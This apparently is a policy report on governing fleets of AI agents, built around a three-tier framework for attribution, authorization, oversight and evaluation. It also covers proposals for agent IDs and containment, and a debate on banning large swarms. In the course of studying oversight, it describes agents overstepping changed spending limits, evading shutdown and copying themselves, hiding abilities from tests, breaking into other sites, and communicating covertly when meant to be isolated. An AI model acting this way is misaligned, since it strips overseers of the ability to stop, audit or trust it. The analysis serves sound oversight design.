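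Slow answers show that reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues describe a less visible failure, in which tired reviewers approve requests by reflex and trust the agents too much to notice mistakes. They recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An owner can also slip known mistakes into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

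### How responsibility changes across three tiers

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, divide uses of agents into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations govern their own agents under an agreed set of rules. In open environments, agents interact without any central authority, though some of their owners may adopt common standards.

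A company can leave the first tier without noticing. If a customer sends an AI agent to argue for a refund on a broken lamp, the retailer's refund agents are dealing with an agent the retailer doesn't govern.

The framework covers four practices at each tier. Attribution means finding out which agents caused an outcome and who was behind them. Authorization means ensuring each agent acts with its owner's permission. Oversight means people can see what agents are doing and intervene. Evaluation means testing, before and during use, whether the system is fit for its purpose.

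| Practice | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The company logs every step and links each agent to a named owner | Each company signs its own records, and a shared identity system joins them | Nobody can issue identities to all agents, so some actions can't be traced to any owner |
| Authorization | Agents recheck permission before each sensitive action | Both sides confirm the terms, and owners get time to cancel | Owners control only their own agents, and nobody can enforce a general shutdown |
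| Oversight | The company limits reviewers' workload and reserves risky actions for people | Companies share incident reports and monitor the whole population of agents | Agents' messages may become unreadable to people, and nobody has a duty to prevent it |
| Evaluation | The company tests all its agents together | Companies run joint tests | Unknown agents can hide abilities, and old tests may stop reflecting current conditions |

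Attribution can fail even when one company runs everything. Its records may be incomplete, or complete but unclear about which step was decisive. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many reasonable actions together. If all 1,000 refund agents use one login, the records may not show which agent made a payment. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to assign accountability to particular roles in advance instead of looking for a culprit later. A distributed fleet can have a named owner as easily as a centralized one.

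Their example of failed authorization also shows how an order to stop can fail. A company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, an employee realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. An order to stop also withdraws permission, so an agent that checks permission only at the start of a job would miss it too.

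Under federated governance, the shared rules can include circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading or suspend agents when their combined behavior looks dangerous. In open environments, nobody has the authority to do this for everyone. Reid and colleagues' most worrying case is an agent that can copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. An owner can reduce this risk by capping spending or using a less capable model, but no party could order all the copies to stop.

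Even when every agent has an owner, it can be unclear who is responsible for a harm. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that a person who authorizes an agent is bound by the deals it makes, but nobody authorizes the prices and customs that emerge from thousands of such deals. In simulated markets, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In an experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, groups of agents could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent showed that preference individually.

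Baronchelli prefers dividing powers among different institutions, as in financial markets, to relying on a single sovereign. He asks whether a person harmed by many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Better records would help investigate such a harm but would not give anyone that authority.

### Identity and containment across companies

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarizes proposals published in September 2026 that try to fill some of these gaps. They came from a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo calls for standard agent IDs, model registries, and tests of how agents behave with other companies' systems. It also calls for continuous monitoring, automated containment that works as fast as the agents do, and ways to report incidents before they spread. It proposes liability rules, insurance,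 and purchasing standards to give companies a reason to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* also describes registries, IDs, and central incident reports as a basis for public oversight.

IDs would be most useful where one person can run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook to about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. An ID tied to a verified owner would let others count all of one person's agents as one party. But companies can issue IDs only to agents on their own platforms, and people who run agents on their own computers may never register them.

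Automated containment has the same weakness as other automatic stops, but on a larger scale. A false alarm could halt the agents of companies that did nothing wrong, and a captor could trigger one deliberately to disable a competitor. It therefore matters a great deal who operates the containment system and who can appeal. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the agenda still included the question of who should carry out the five sets of measures.

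### Should large swarms be illegal?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues for outlawing large swarms of them. He says a person needs to follow what agents do, which is possible only with "perhaps fewer than ten", and that even a group of people could not keep track of more. He points to several 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' sites. He also notes that Google DeepMind researchers rely on agents to monitor one another, and says they admit that how to do this is an unsolved problem.

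The best reply is that the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. Nine agents with free access to the retailer's bank account could do more harm than 1,000 that can only read receipts. If the nine worked 111 times as fast, they would take about as many actions as the 1,000. A ban would have prohibited OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, an achievement Davenport himself calls impressive.

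People also don't have to monitor every action. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send unusual, irreversible or high-impact ones to a person. The refund fleet's 12 reviewers could then supervise 1,000 agents in normal conditions. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argues that safety will depend on the environment agents share, which suggests regulating their tools and access instead of the number of agents.

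This reply doesn't remove Davenport's concern. A wrong rule that adds 1,000 small refunds might never produce an action risky enough for a person to see, and automated monitors may miss the same errors as the agents. Fleet size is still a useful trigger for stricter requirements, as Cummings and Koopman propose for robotaxis. For example, a regulator could require the owner of a large fleet to show how quickly it can stop every agent and how its reviewers would handle three times as many requests.

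Either kind of rule also needs a way to decide which agents belong to the same fleet, and the owner's design may not settle this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. Judged by their intended design, those agents would have complied with a ban on groups of ten or more. An owner who plans to stop one group and leave the rest running should therefore check which agents have been in contact.
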